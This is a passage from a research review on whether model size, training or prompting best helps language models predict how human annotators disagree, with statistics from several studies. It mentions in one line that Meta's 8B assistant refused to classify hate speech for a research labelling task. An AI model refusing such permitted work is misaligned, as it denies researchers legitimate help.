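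The small gain on tweets where annotators split 3 to 2 may also reflect a limit in the data, since another five annotators might have produced the opposite majority. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that all these results come from a single dataset.

Lu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models show the same gap between clear-cut and contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a drop on contested texts, and its 13 models include GPT-5.5. Davidson sorted pairs of simulated posts by how much reasoning each model wrote about them. The models chose the same post as the human participant in 75% to 95% of the pairs they wrote the least about, but in only 51% to 63% of the pairs they wrote the most about. Neither result isolates the effect of size.

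### Five sizes, from 8B to 671B

Ni and colleagues measured how well language models choose the majority label, identify which items people dispute, and predict the share of people who would say "yes". Their five datasets cover hate speech on the social network Gab, people's preferences between chatbot answers, and three yes/no labels for whether an online comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Every item had at least four annotators.

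They drew two test sets from each dataset. The first is a random sample of 1,000 items, many of them clear-cut. The second is a set of 200 contested items, on which at least two annotators dissented and they made up between a third and a half of the total.

They tested each of the five model sizes in 30 settings, combining five datasets, three modes of reasoning, and prompts with or without five worked examples. In each setting, they asked the models to state a distribution and calculated the correlation, across the five sizes, between performance and the logarithm of the number of parameters. A positive correlation means that larger models tended to do better.

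| What the model had to do | Items | Settings in which performance rose with size |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the majority label (F1) | Random | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| Tell which items people dispute (variance correlation) | Random | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Predict the share of each label (distribution gap) | Random | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Predict the share of each label (distribution gap) | Contested | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |

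As this view predicts, size helps most reliably with the majority label and least reliably with the shares on contested items. On those items, 17 of the 30 settings improved with size, which is close to what chance would give, although a statistical test that also accounts for the strength of each correlation found a slight overall improvement (*p* < 0.05). Improvement was more common with reasoning models (eight of ten settings) than with ordinary models (nine of 20).

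Much of the pattern in the table comes from one dataset, negative emotion, where both measures of disagreement got worse with size in all six settings while the majority label improved in five. Without that dataset, performance on the random items rose with size in 21 of 24 settings for the majority label, 22 for the variance correlation and 21 for the distribution gap. So on the other four datasets, size helped with predicting disagreement about as often as with predicting the majority, as long as the test set contained the usual mix of items. The result on contested items remains weak without negative emotion, with improvement in only 14 of 24 settings. The results from Ni and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that the effect of size differs between contested and ordinary items than that it differs between predicting disagreement and predicting majorities.

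The study's design limits what these counts can show. Each trend is based on five data points, so a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only five of the 120 correlations do. The counts also record the direction of each trend but not how large it is. The 30 settings are not independent tests because the same few models appear in all of them, so one model that is poor at this kind of task can skew the trends in many settings.

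The comparison across sizes also mixes model families. The 8B and 70B models derive from Meta's Llama, the 14B and 32B models from Alibaba's Qwen, and the 671B models are from DeepSeek. This matters particularly for negative emotion. With ordinary models and no worked examples, the variance correlation there rises from 0.28 at 8B to 0.34 at 14B and 0.44 at 32B, then falls slightly to 0.41 at 70B and sharply to 0.21 at 671B. The sharp drop could be an effect of very large size, but it could just as well come from how DeepSeek trained its model.

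Comparing only the two Llama-based models removes part of this problem. The figures below are distribution gaps, so lower is better. They are again for ordinary models without worked examples.

| Dataset | Random items, 8B | Random items, 70B | Contested items, 8B | Contested items, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.290 | 0.238 | 0.317 | 0.262 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.277 | 0.263 | 0.182 | 0.294 |
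| Positive emotion | 0.357 | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.307 |
| Negative emotion | 0.294 | 0.245 | 0.296 | 0.277 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.309 | 0.258 | 0.165 | 0.225 |

On random items, the larger model is closer to people on all five datasets. On contested items, it is closer on two and further away on three. This is the clearest support for the view in Ni and colleagues' data, though the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Meta's own 8B assistant refused to classify hate speech and they instead used a version that another team had trained from the same base model.

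Hate speech is an exception to the claim that size does little for contested items. As models got larger, the gap on contested hate speech shrank by about as much as the gap on random items, and it shrank in five of the six ways of running the models. The claim fits preferences between chatbot answers much better, since the gap on contested items there shrank in only one of the six.

Even where size helps, the larger models' estimates remain far from the human shares. By design, the minority on every contested item is at least a third, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. Only one of the table's ten figures for contested items is that low, and it belongs to the smaller model. The comparison is a little unfair because the program's answer relies on the items being contested, which the models were not told. Still, it suggests that the models' main failing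 on these items is that they do not identify close splits.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

The largest recent study of the question is about advice rather than labels. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, started from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They had a language model turn the questionnaire statements into short requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. Three annotators checked every request, and one objection was enough to remove it. This left 2,262 requests. For each one, ten people from a pool of 550, most of them living in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better action.

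In one dilemma, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs is as frightened as they are, and asks whether to admit it or appear calm. Ninety percent of the human participants favoured hiding the fear. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it, on the grounds that vulnerability builds trust.

Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, and a separate model recorded which of the two actions each answer recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of these records by hand and found no errors. They then measured the difference between the share of answers that favoured an action and the share of people who did. With two options, this difference is the distribution gap.

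On dilemmas where at least 80% of people agreed, models below 25B parameters followed the human majority much less often than larger ones, and they did little better than guessing where the consensus was weakest. Closed models and models of 120B or more did far better, but they too matched the majority less often as the consensus weakened. Where 80% to 90% of people agreed, even the best models matched the majority only a little over 80% of the time. Some of the most advanced models recommended the opposite of what most people preferred in 15% to 20% of cases.

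The closed models differ from the small open ones in training as well as size, so this comparison, like Ni and colleagues', does not isolate the effect of size. The study includes no open model between 25B and 120B parameters, so its results cannot show at what size the improvement begins.

On dilemmas that split people evenly, all 25 models gave much more uniform answers than people did, so moving to a larger model did not produce the variety seen in people's answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues define agreement as the share of answers that favour the more popular action, which ranges from 50% for an even split to 100% when every answer is the same. On these dilemmas, agreement among a model's 20 answers averaged more than 91%. A model equally likely to choose either action would have averaged about 59%, because of chance variation among 20 answers. The distribution gap for an evenly split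 dilemma is the agreement minus 50 percentage points, so the average gap was above 41 points out of a possible 50.

A person who answered the same dilemma 20 times would probably be fairly consistent too, so comparing a single model with ten different people may not be fair. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took one answer from each of ten models, all from different model series, and treated them as a panel of ten annotators. Agreement within this panel never fell below 83%, even where people were evenly split. Models from different companies therefore tend to take the same side of a dilemma that divides people, and someone who consults a second assistant is unlikely to get a different answer.

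Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. A person who asks for advice usually wants the better option, and might reasonably expect the same answer tomorrow. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnosis, not a target, and do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the range of human opinion. They are concerned that if one model advises millions of people and always takes the same side of an evenly balanced question, it pushes all of them in the same direction. In a simulated survey, or a dataset where a model replaces a panel of annotators, the loss of variety is plainly an error.

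A more serious objection is that the models had to take a side. The prompt limited each answer to two sentences and required it to recommend exactly one action. Taubenfeld and colleagues included these instructions because most models otherwise tended to say that either option was possible, which would have left little to measure. Human participants could also answer that the two actions were about equally good, but they did so in only 7% of their votes, and excluding those votes did not change the main conclusions.

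Even when instructed to commit, a model could have recommended one action in half of its 20 answers and the other in the rest, much as ten people who each had to choose would divide between them. But a model that rates one action slightly higher is likely to recommend it every time, even if it could estimate that people are evenly split. The study is therefore strong evidence about how models behave when a user presses them for a decision, but much weaker evidence about whether larger models can estimate how divided people are.

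## The view that training and prompting matter more than size

Suppose 60% of people would call a post offensive, and a developer rewards a model for giving the same answer as a person picked at random. A model that always answers "offensive" agrees with that person 60% of the time. A model that answers "offensive" 60% of the time reproduces the spread of opinion perfectly, but it gets a lower reward because it agrees with that person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

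If a share *p* of people choose the label "offensive" and the model gives that label with probability *q*, the expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This is linear in *q* with slope 2*p* − 1, so when *p* is above one half, a model of any size maximizes agreement by always giving the majority label. A larger model may estimate *p* more precisely, but training for agreement does not reward it for reflecting that share in its answers. On this view, such training should produce the uniform advice that Taubenfeld and colleagues observed, and the remedy is to train or prompt models differently.

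### What each kind of training rewards

Base models learn from a different objective. For each word of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 60% of writers in some context would write "offensive" and the rest "fine", the average loss is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The two objectives therefore favour different answers to the same post:

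| Model's probability of "offensive" | Agreement with a random person (higher is better) | Average prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 52% | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 59.8% | 1.848 |

Hu and colleagues describe the contrast as one between mass-covering and mode-seeking objectives. A mass-covering objective, such as next-word prediction, averages the model's errors over the answers people give. It heavily penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to an answer that people do give, so the model has to keep some probability on every common answer. A mode-seeking objective, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), averages over the model's own answers. It does not penalise the model for never producing a minority answer, so the model can end up giving only one popular answer.

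RLHF removes the minority answer mainly by changing the distribution that training aims for. With only two options, even a mode-seeking objective could reproduce a 60 to 40 split if that split were the target. In standard RLHF, the ideal trained model multiplies the base model's odds by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If the base model says "offensive" 60% of the time and the reward is the chance of agreeing with a random person, Δ is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the model says "offensive" 92% of the time. Real raters judge whole answers, not bare labels, so this calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

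### Instruction tuning where people agree and where they do not

Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on 13 pairs of models from their SimBench benchmark, each pair a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when people split evenly over all the options. On the questions with the most agreement, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (*r* = −0.942) and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8.

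For a yes/no label, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. If five annotators split 4 to 1 on a tweet, the entropy is 0.72, and if they split 3 to 2, it is 0.97. If the pattern carries over to offensive language, instruction tuning should help slightly with the 4-to-1 tweet and hurt with the 3-to-2 tweet.

The correlation is so strong partly because it describes averages over many questions. Error varies far more across individual questions, and a regression that includes the dataset, the model and the level of disagreement explains only 17% of that variation. The base models' advantage on divided questions may also have little to do with knowledge. Most of them score only slightly better than a guess that gives every answer an equal share, and that guess does well on divided questions anyway.

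Hu and colleagues also used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Instruction tuning raised scores by 4.72 points overall. It lowered the entropy of the models' predictions, which reduced scores by 1.74 points, while its other effects added 6.46. The loss of spread therefore did less harm than the other effects did good, at least on a benchmark with many questions on which people agree. The split is imprecise, because some of the 6.46 points may come from the different methods used to obtain shares from models with and without instruction tuning.

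The Centaur models are Llama models fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The 70B version scores 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. It gains by keeping the base model's strength on questions that divide people, whereas the instruction-tuned version gains on questions where people agree. The 8B model from the same project scores higher, at 14.50, though heavier compression of the 70B model may explain part of the gap.

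### Asking for shares instead of answers

The way a researcher asks the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Ni and colleagues compared distributions stated by the model with distributions sampled from its answers. They did this in 120 settings, keeping everything else in each setting the same, with models from 8B to 70B. Stated distributions gave a better variance correlation in 95% of settings. They also gave a smaller distribution gap in 92.5% of settings on random items and 98.3% on contested ones. But they did better on the majority label in only 28.3% of settings.

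The prompts partly explain this result. Ni and colleagues obtained the sampled distributions by asking for the most likely label, so little variation was to be expected. The comparison still matters because researchers often sample a model several times and treat variation among its answers as a sign of uncertainty.

Telling ordinary instruction-tuned models to think step by step before answering also helped. In Ni and colleagues' tests, it reduced the distribution gap on contested items in 35 of 50 settings. The table gives the gap on contested items, averaged over the five model sizes, for prompts without worked examples. The last column is for reasoning models.

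| Dataset | Ordinary models, direct answer | Ordinary models, step by step | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

On contested items, step-by-step prompting narrowed the gap on all five datasets, while moving from the 8B to the 70B Llama model narrowed it on two and widened it on three. Adding that one instruction therefore helped more than a ninefold increase in size. But the benefit depends on the rest of the prompt. When Ni and colleagues also supplied worked examples, step-by-step prompting changed the average gap by 0.007 or less on four of the five datasets and clearly helped only on hate speech.

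### Examples in the prompt

Giving a model worked examples does not always help it predict how divided people are. Ni and colleagues used five examples: two clear positives, two clear negatives and one disputed item. The examples reduced the distribution gap in 12 of 15 settings on random hate speech items, but increased it in all 15 on preferences between chatbot answers.

*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hate speech about Brexit, abusive messages to chatbots and the MD-Agreement tweets from earlier sections. Its main measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. On the MD-Agreement tweets, DeepSeek 7B scored 0.28 when prompted to act as an expert, and 0.14 when also prompted to consider the perspectives of different groups. Adding one example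 of each label to the second prompt raised the divergence to 0.18. On the abusive messages, however, the instruction to consider several perspectives raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.18.

Muscato and colleagues also tried choosing examples on which annotators had strongly disagreed, with inconsistent results. When asked to state the shares directly, the models kept repeating a few patterns, such as 0.9 and 0.1. When asked for a list of individual annotators' labels, they often gave every annotator the same one. Asking for a single label and using the probability the model gave to it worked better. These results suggest that stated shares are not a safe default for small models. They do not contradict Ni and colleagues, who compared stated shares with repeated sampling, not token probabilities.

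Giving GPT-4o examples made it better at predicting the majority label but slightly worse at matching how annotators split. Lu and colleagues tried seven combinations of clear-cut and contested examples. On tweets with a 3 to 2 split, all seven raised accuracy, from 60.9% to between 61.2% and 63.9%. They also measured the squared difference between the share of annotators who said "offensive" and the model's average answer over five levels of randomness. This error rose in all seven cases, from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211. The examples seem to have made the model more consistent, which helps it predict the majority label but moves its answers further from those of a divided panel.

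### Reasoning models and extra computation

If training on problems with one right answer makes models worse at representing disagreement, reasoning models should do badly on contested items. Ni and colleagues compared them with ordinary models built on the same base models. The reasoning models had the smaller distribution gap in only nine of 50 settings on contested items, compared with 31 on random items.

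The averages in the table above are more favorable to the reasoning models than nine out of 50 suggests. On all five datasets, the reasoning models did worse than ordinary models that worked step by step, but on four they did better than ordinary models that answered directly. The problem therefore probably lies in how the models learned to use written reasoning, not in writing it out. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions from the same prompt. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people from different backgrounds.

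Ni and colleagues made reasoning models continue when they tried to finish, a technique that improves results in mathematics, but it rarely made a significant difference to how well they predicted disagreement. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from more reasoning on SimBench either. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 1.2 points from higher reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 1.3 points when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning is a poor model of people, who often answer by rule of thumb. Ni and colleagues did find that reasoning helped on contested labels. The results may differ because most SimBench tasks involve predicting what a group believes or would do, and the prompts contain no labelling guidelines to reason about.

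Another way to spend more computation is to generate several predictions and keep the best. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had the reasoning model Qwen3 32B predict the distribution of human labels ten times for each item. A second model graded every step of the reasoning, and they kept the prediction with the highest average grade. In mathematics this method raised the rate of correct answers by 14% on one set of problems and 18% on another. On human disagreement it did almost nothing, as the distances from the human distribution show (lower is better):

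| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best-graded of ten | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Closest of ten, chosen with the human answers | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The last row shows that much better predictions were often among the ten, but the grader could not pick them out. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that the cause is how current reasoning models are trained. The steps the models wrote about disagreement were vague, which makes them hard to grade, and the models wrote roughly ten times as much on competition mathematics as on these tasks.

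Averaging the ten predictions helped on every dataset, but this doesn't show that the model understands disagreement. By the triangle inequality, the average prediction is never farther from the human distribution than the separate predictions are on average, and it is closer when errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging is therefore an easy and safe way to improve stated distributions from a model of any size.

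### Training on human labels

The most direct evidence that training matters comes from models trained on the annotators' own labels. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-V3-large, on thousands of items with several human labels each. Each encoder has only about 0.4B parameters and reads a text and outputs a number, but doesn't write. The training minimised the squared difference between that number and the share of annotators who said "yes".

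On random hate speech items, DeBERTa's distribution gap was 0.115, compared with 0.135 for the best result from any large model, including the 671B ones. The encoders also did better on all three emotion labels, on both random and contested items. They did worse on random chatbot preferences (0.269 against 0.230) and on contested hate speech (0.246 for the better encoder against 0.170 for the best large model).

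Some of the encoders' success on contested items may be misleading. On contested chatbot preferences, ModernBERT had a gap of only 0.094, far better than any large model. But its variance correlation on random items from the same dataset was 0.003, so it could not tell disputed items from the rest. It had probably learned to predict a near-even split for every item. The emotion results are more convincing because the encoders also had higher variance correlations than the large models on that task.

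Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to label the MD-Agreement tweets, using 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement. Their work allows a rough comparison between training and size.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, all tweets | Accuracy, 3–2 tweets | Squared error, 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.92 | 54.09 | 0.229 |
| Fine-tuned on unanimous tweets | 75.79 | 58.18 | 0.237 |
| Fine-tuned on 3–2 tweets | 73.99 | 56.31 | 0.167 |
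| Fine-tuned on all three levels | 84.23 | 64.37 | 0.215 |

Training on all three levels raised accuracy on the 3–2 tweets by about ten points, while going from 8B to 70B parameters without fine-tuning raised it by less than three. The fine-tuned 8B model was more accurate than GPT-4o on both the full test set and the 3–2 tweets. Lu and colleagues obtained similar results with Qwen2.5 7B. But the model trained on all levels saw more tweets than the others, so its lead does not come only from the mixture of levels.

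The model trained only on tweets that split annotators 3–2 predicted labels less accurately than the best model, but it had by far the lowest squared error in predicting the split on such tweets. Its error of 0.167 shows that it varied its answers to the same tweet, because a model that matched the majority 56% of the time and never varied its answers would have an error of about 0.25. Its predictions were still far from the annotators' split. A program that always predicted 50% would have an error of only 0.01 on these tweets, because the true share is always 40% or 60%.

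Fine-tuning does not always help. *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) tests direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other, on two versions of Llama 3 8B. The study used about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary in which three annotators had judged whether a particular word was hateful. The models were trained to say whether all, most, few or none of the annotators would call it hateful. The F1 score, averaged over the four answers, rose from 0.308 to 0.311 for a version that had already been through RLHF, but fell from 0.271 to 0.240 for a version without RLHF.

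The version with RLHF was worse at predicting the majority label (0.640 against 0.760) but better at predicting how many annotators would agree, which fits poorly with the simple view that RLHF destroys a model's ability to capture disagreement. With three annotators per sentence, the difference between "most" and "few" is a single vote, so the low scores may also reflect noise in the labels.

### Training methods meant to preserve the spread

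If training for a single good answer removes the spread of answers, a different objective might restore it. Two recent methods try this. The first, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), returns to next-word prediction. It assembles more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including opinion surveys, subjective labels and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many answers to it, often from one person. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. If 60 of 100 people in the data say "offensive", the model minimises its average loss by giving that answer a probability of 60%, as in the earlier table. Training stops after one pass through the data so that the model learns the shares rather than memorising individual answers.

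Sorensen and colleagues first tested the effect of ordinary instruction tuning by giving models examples of a person's answers, or of draws from an unfamiliar distribution, and having them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with base models and raised it in seven. On eight standard tests of ability, examples helped the tuned models as much as the base models, so tuning had not simply removed the ability to learn from a prompt.

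Instruction tuning can harm a model's probability estimates much more than its accuracy. On questions from the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma 3 12B predicted a person's next answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. But the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because the instruction-tuned model gave very little probability to the person's actual answer when it predicted wrongly. With Spectrum Tuning, the loss was 1.36 and the accuracy 42.6%. Across 15 such comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 and tied in one, while mostly matching its accuracy.

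The second method keeps reinforcement learning but changes the reward. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, set out to repair the mismatch that Meister and colleagues had shown with a biased coin. Told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5 1.5B still gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Their training has the model answer the same prompt 64 times and scores each answer *x* as

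2 × (target share of *x* − share of *x* among the other 63 answers)

Suppose the target is 60% "offensive" and 59 of the model's 64 answers are "offensive". Each "offensive" answer scores 2 × (0.60 − 0.92) = −0.64, and each of the five "not offensive" answers scores 2 × (0.40 − 0.06) = +0.67. Training then makes the rarer answer more common until the shares match the target. Giving the whole group a single score would not work with the usual algorithm, which subtracts the group's average from each score, because every answer would end up with zero.

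On new survey questions and draws from an urn, this training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance variation would produce. On an unfamiliar task about the book preferences of different groups, it removed 61% to 72%. The trained 1.5B model came closer to the target shares than an untrained Llama 3.1 8B on every test of this kind. The training also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.1 points.

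In most of these tests the prompt gave the model the correct shares, so the method mainly corrects how the model samples its answers. A model that wrongly estimates that 90% of people find a post offensive would still reproduce that figure. Arabi and colleagues also tried prompts that left out the shares, so the model had to infer them from details such as the respondents' country. Training still removed 56% to 69% of the excess error, which suggests that some of the benefit remains when the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

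Correcting a model's output takes less computation than retraining the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used human survey data to adjust the distributions from five models. With the best of three ways of obtaining a distribution, OLMo 2 7B scored 59.8 for its match with human opinion before the correction, while the other four models, which include Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.5, scored between 84.8 and 89.4. After the correction, OLMo scored 85.1 and the others between 87.1 and 89.0, which nearly closed the gap between the small model and the large ones. However, the correction slightly lowered the scores of three of the other four. It also requires human answers to similar questions, which a platform may not have for a new kind of post.

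### How size changes the effect of training

Supporters of larger models can reply that the effect of training depends on size, so the two are not competing explanations. The SimBench scores are good evidence for this. The table shows how many points each of the 13 base models gained or lost from instruction tuning.

| Family | Change in score from instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: −20.9; 7B: −2.4; 14B: +8.8; 32B: +11.5; 72B: +14.3 |
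| OLMo 2 | 7B: −23.9; 13B: −4.2; 32B: +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: −1.3; 12B: +11.0; 27B: +12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: −4.3; 70B: +15.4 |

Instruction tuning made every model of 8B or less worse at predicting human answers and every model of 14B or more better, so a study's conclusion about its effect would depend on the model sizes tested. Small models may simply be bad at writing sensible percentages. The scores also average over all questions, and most of the room for improvement is on questions where people agree, so the table does not show that large instruction-tuned models avoid the losses on divided questions.

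The OLMo 2 developers also released versions from intermediate stages of training. At 13B, training on example answers lowered the score from 13.8 to −20.5, and preference training (DPO) then raised it to 9.4. At 32B, the score was 11.3 after training on example answers and 19.8 after DPO. Preference training therefore raised the score at 13B and 32B but lowered it at 7B, so it does not always cause the harm attributed to it in the 60% versus 52% argument.

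Whether size helps also depends on what the models are asked to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. In one task, the models stated what share of a group gave each answer. In the other, they answered many times in free text as members of the group, and a separate model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The figures are total variation distances, averaged over the general public and six demographic groups. Guessing equal shares for every answer would score 0.271.

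| Model | Stated shares, base | Stated shares, instruction-tuned | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The base model did better on sampled answers in every pair, and all three instruction-tuned models did worse than a guess of equal shares. The instruction-tuned model did better on stated shares in the two larger pairs. From the smaller Olmo model to the larger, the error in stated shares fell by about a third with instruction tuning and a fifth without it, but the error in sampled answers rose in both cases. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence, but they suggest that a larger model estimates people's views more accurately while its own answers stay just as uniform.

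Claude Opus 4.6 stated the shares with an error of 0.142, the lowest in the study. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether a base model of that size would still be better at sampled answers, because developers do not release the base versions of their frontier models.

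## How much agreement is possible on contested items

Going from Llama 3 8B to 70B raised accuracy about half as much on tweets where annotators split 3 to 2 as on unanimous ones. Either larger models fail on contested items, or the labels leave little room for accuracy to improve. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, a random group of five will still have a majority for "not offensive" about 32% of the time. A model that answers "offensive" is then marked wrong, even though most people would give the same answer.

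For two of their question sets, Nie and colleagues chose sentence pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had backed the majority label, and gathered 100 new answers for each pair. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items in one set and 32% in the other. For one item, annotators read a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones and judged whether it followed that she was listening to music. Three of the original five said yes, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that it was neither definitely true nor definitely false.

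### The limit for a panel of five

The following calculation is original to this report. It shows the accuracy of an ideal model that is given the exact share *p* of people who would call each post offensive and always predicts the label most people would choose. The model has no information about which five people sat on the panel.

1. Assume for now that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally common among posts (a uniform prior).
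2. For a post with share *p*, the chance that exactly three of five annotators say "offensive" is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².
3. The ideal model matches that majority only if *p* is above one half. Its accuracy on these posts is therefore the part of the total probability that lies above one half:

∫<sub>½</sub><sup>1</sup> 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² d*p* ÷ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² d*p* = (7/64) ÷ (1/6) = 42/64 = 65.6%

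4. Posts with a 3 to 2 majority for "not offensive" give the same figure by symmetry. Replacing the formula in step 2 with 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) gives 57/64, or 89.1%, for 4 to 1 splits, and *p*⁵ gives 63/64, or 98.4%, for unanimous posts.

A model that reads only the text cannot beat this limit on average. When a panel splits 3 to 2 on a post, the chance that the three said "offensive" is exactly *p*, the share of people who would call the post offensive, so the best guess is the label most people would choose. Under the same assumption, a second panel of five would reverse a 3 to 2 majority 39% of the time and a unanimous label 6% of the time.

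The uniform prior is not quite right for the MD-Agreement tweets, because few people find most of them offensive. The numbers of tweets with zero to five "offensive" votes are 3,669, 2,043, 1,673, 1,389, 1,113 and 866. A Beta distribution (a flexible curve for shares between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.61 and 1.18 predicts the proportion of tweets in each group to within one percentage point. Using this curve instead, the limits become about 99%, 90% and 66.4%, so the limit for tweets split 3 to 2 hardly changes.

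However, five votes per tweet cannot fully determine how the true shares are distributed. If the true share on every 3 to 2 tweet were either 40% or 60%, the limit would be only 60%. As one check, the uniform prior implies that the true majority differs from the panel's on 34% of 3 to 2 items. This is a little more than the 25% and 32% that Nie and colleagues found, although their questions had three possible answers instead of two.

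*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) provides a second check by estimating a related limit for the same tweets. The model has to match one randomly chosen annotator, so the lowest possible error on a tweet is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Estimates of this minimum error, averaged over tweets, range from 0.173 to 0.212. The lower estimate treats the split among the five votes as the exact split among all potential annotators, so it assumes that nobody would dissent on a unanimous tweet. The higher estimate corrects for the small panel and is close to the 0.21 given by the Beta curve above.

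Inoshita also tried to remove careless answers statistically, which reduced the error to 0.137. That figure is only a conservative lower bound, because with so few annotators per item the method cannot separate careless answers from the bias of a small panel. Careless answers also remain in the published labels, so they still affect the score of any model tested on those labels. Such estimates also depend on the method used. On emotion labels, Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. The 65.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate rather than an exact ceiling.

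Human experts do not match every majority label either. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 German TikTok items for hate speech without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all the items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

### What size adds within the limit

The table applies the limits from the uniform prior to Llama 3. The "room" is the distance from a baseline to the limit.

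| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8B | 85.56 | 68.22 | 55.19 |
| Accuracy, 70B | 91.40 | 74.46 | 58.03 |
| Limit | 98.4 | 89.1 | 65.6 |
| Gain as a share of the room above 50% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Gain as a share of the room above always "not offensive" | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of avoidable mistakes removed | 45% | 30% | 27% |

From a 50% baseline, accuracy can rise by 48 points on unanimous tweets but by fewer than 16 on tweets with a 3 to 2 split, and the larger model achieves a bigger share of the possible gain on the split tweets. Always choosing the more common label is a stricter baseline, with an accuracy of 80.9% on unanimous tweets and 54.6% on split tweets. Measured from that baseline, the gain is slightly larger on unanimous tweets.

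The comparison that looked worst for larger models was on tweets where annotators split 3 to 2, where the 70B model made only 6% fewer mistakes than the 8B model. About three quarters of the 8B model's mistakes on those tweets were unavoidable. If only avoidable mistakes are counted, as in the last row, the reduction is 27%, compared with 45% on unanimous tweets.

Much of the raw difference is therefore due to the smaller room for improvement, although some of it remains on two of the three measures after accounting for this. With 3,062 contested tweets, the gain of 2.84 points could be off by up to about 2.5 points in either direction by chance, so the difference between 33% and 26% means little.

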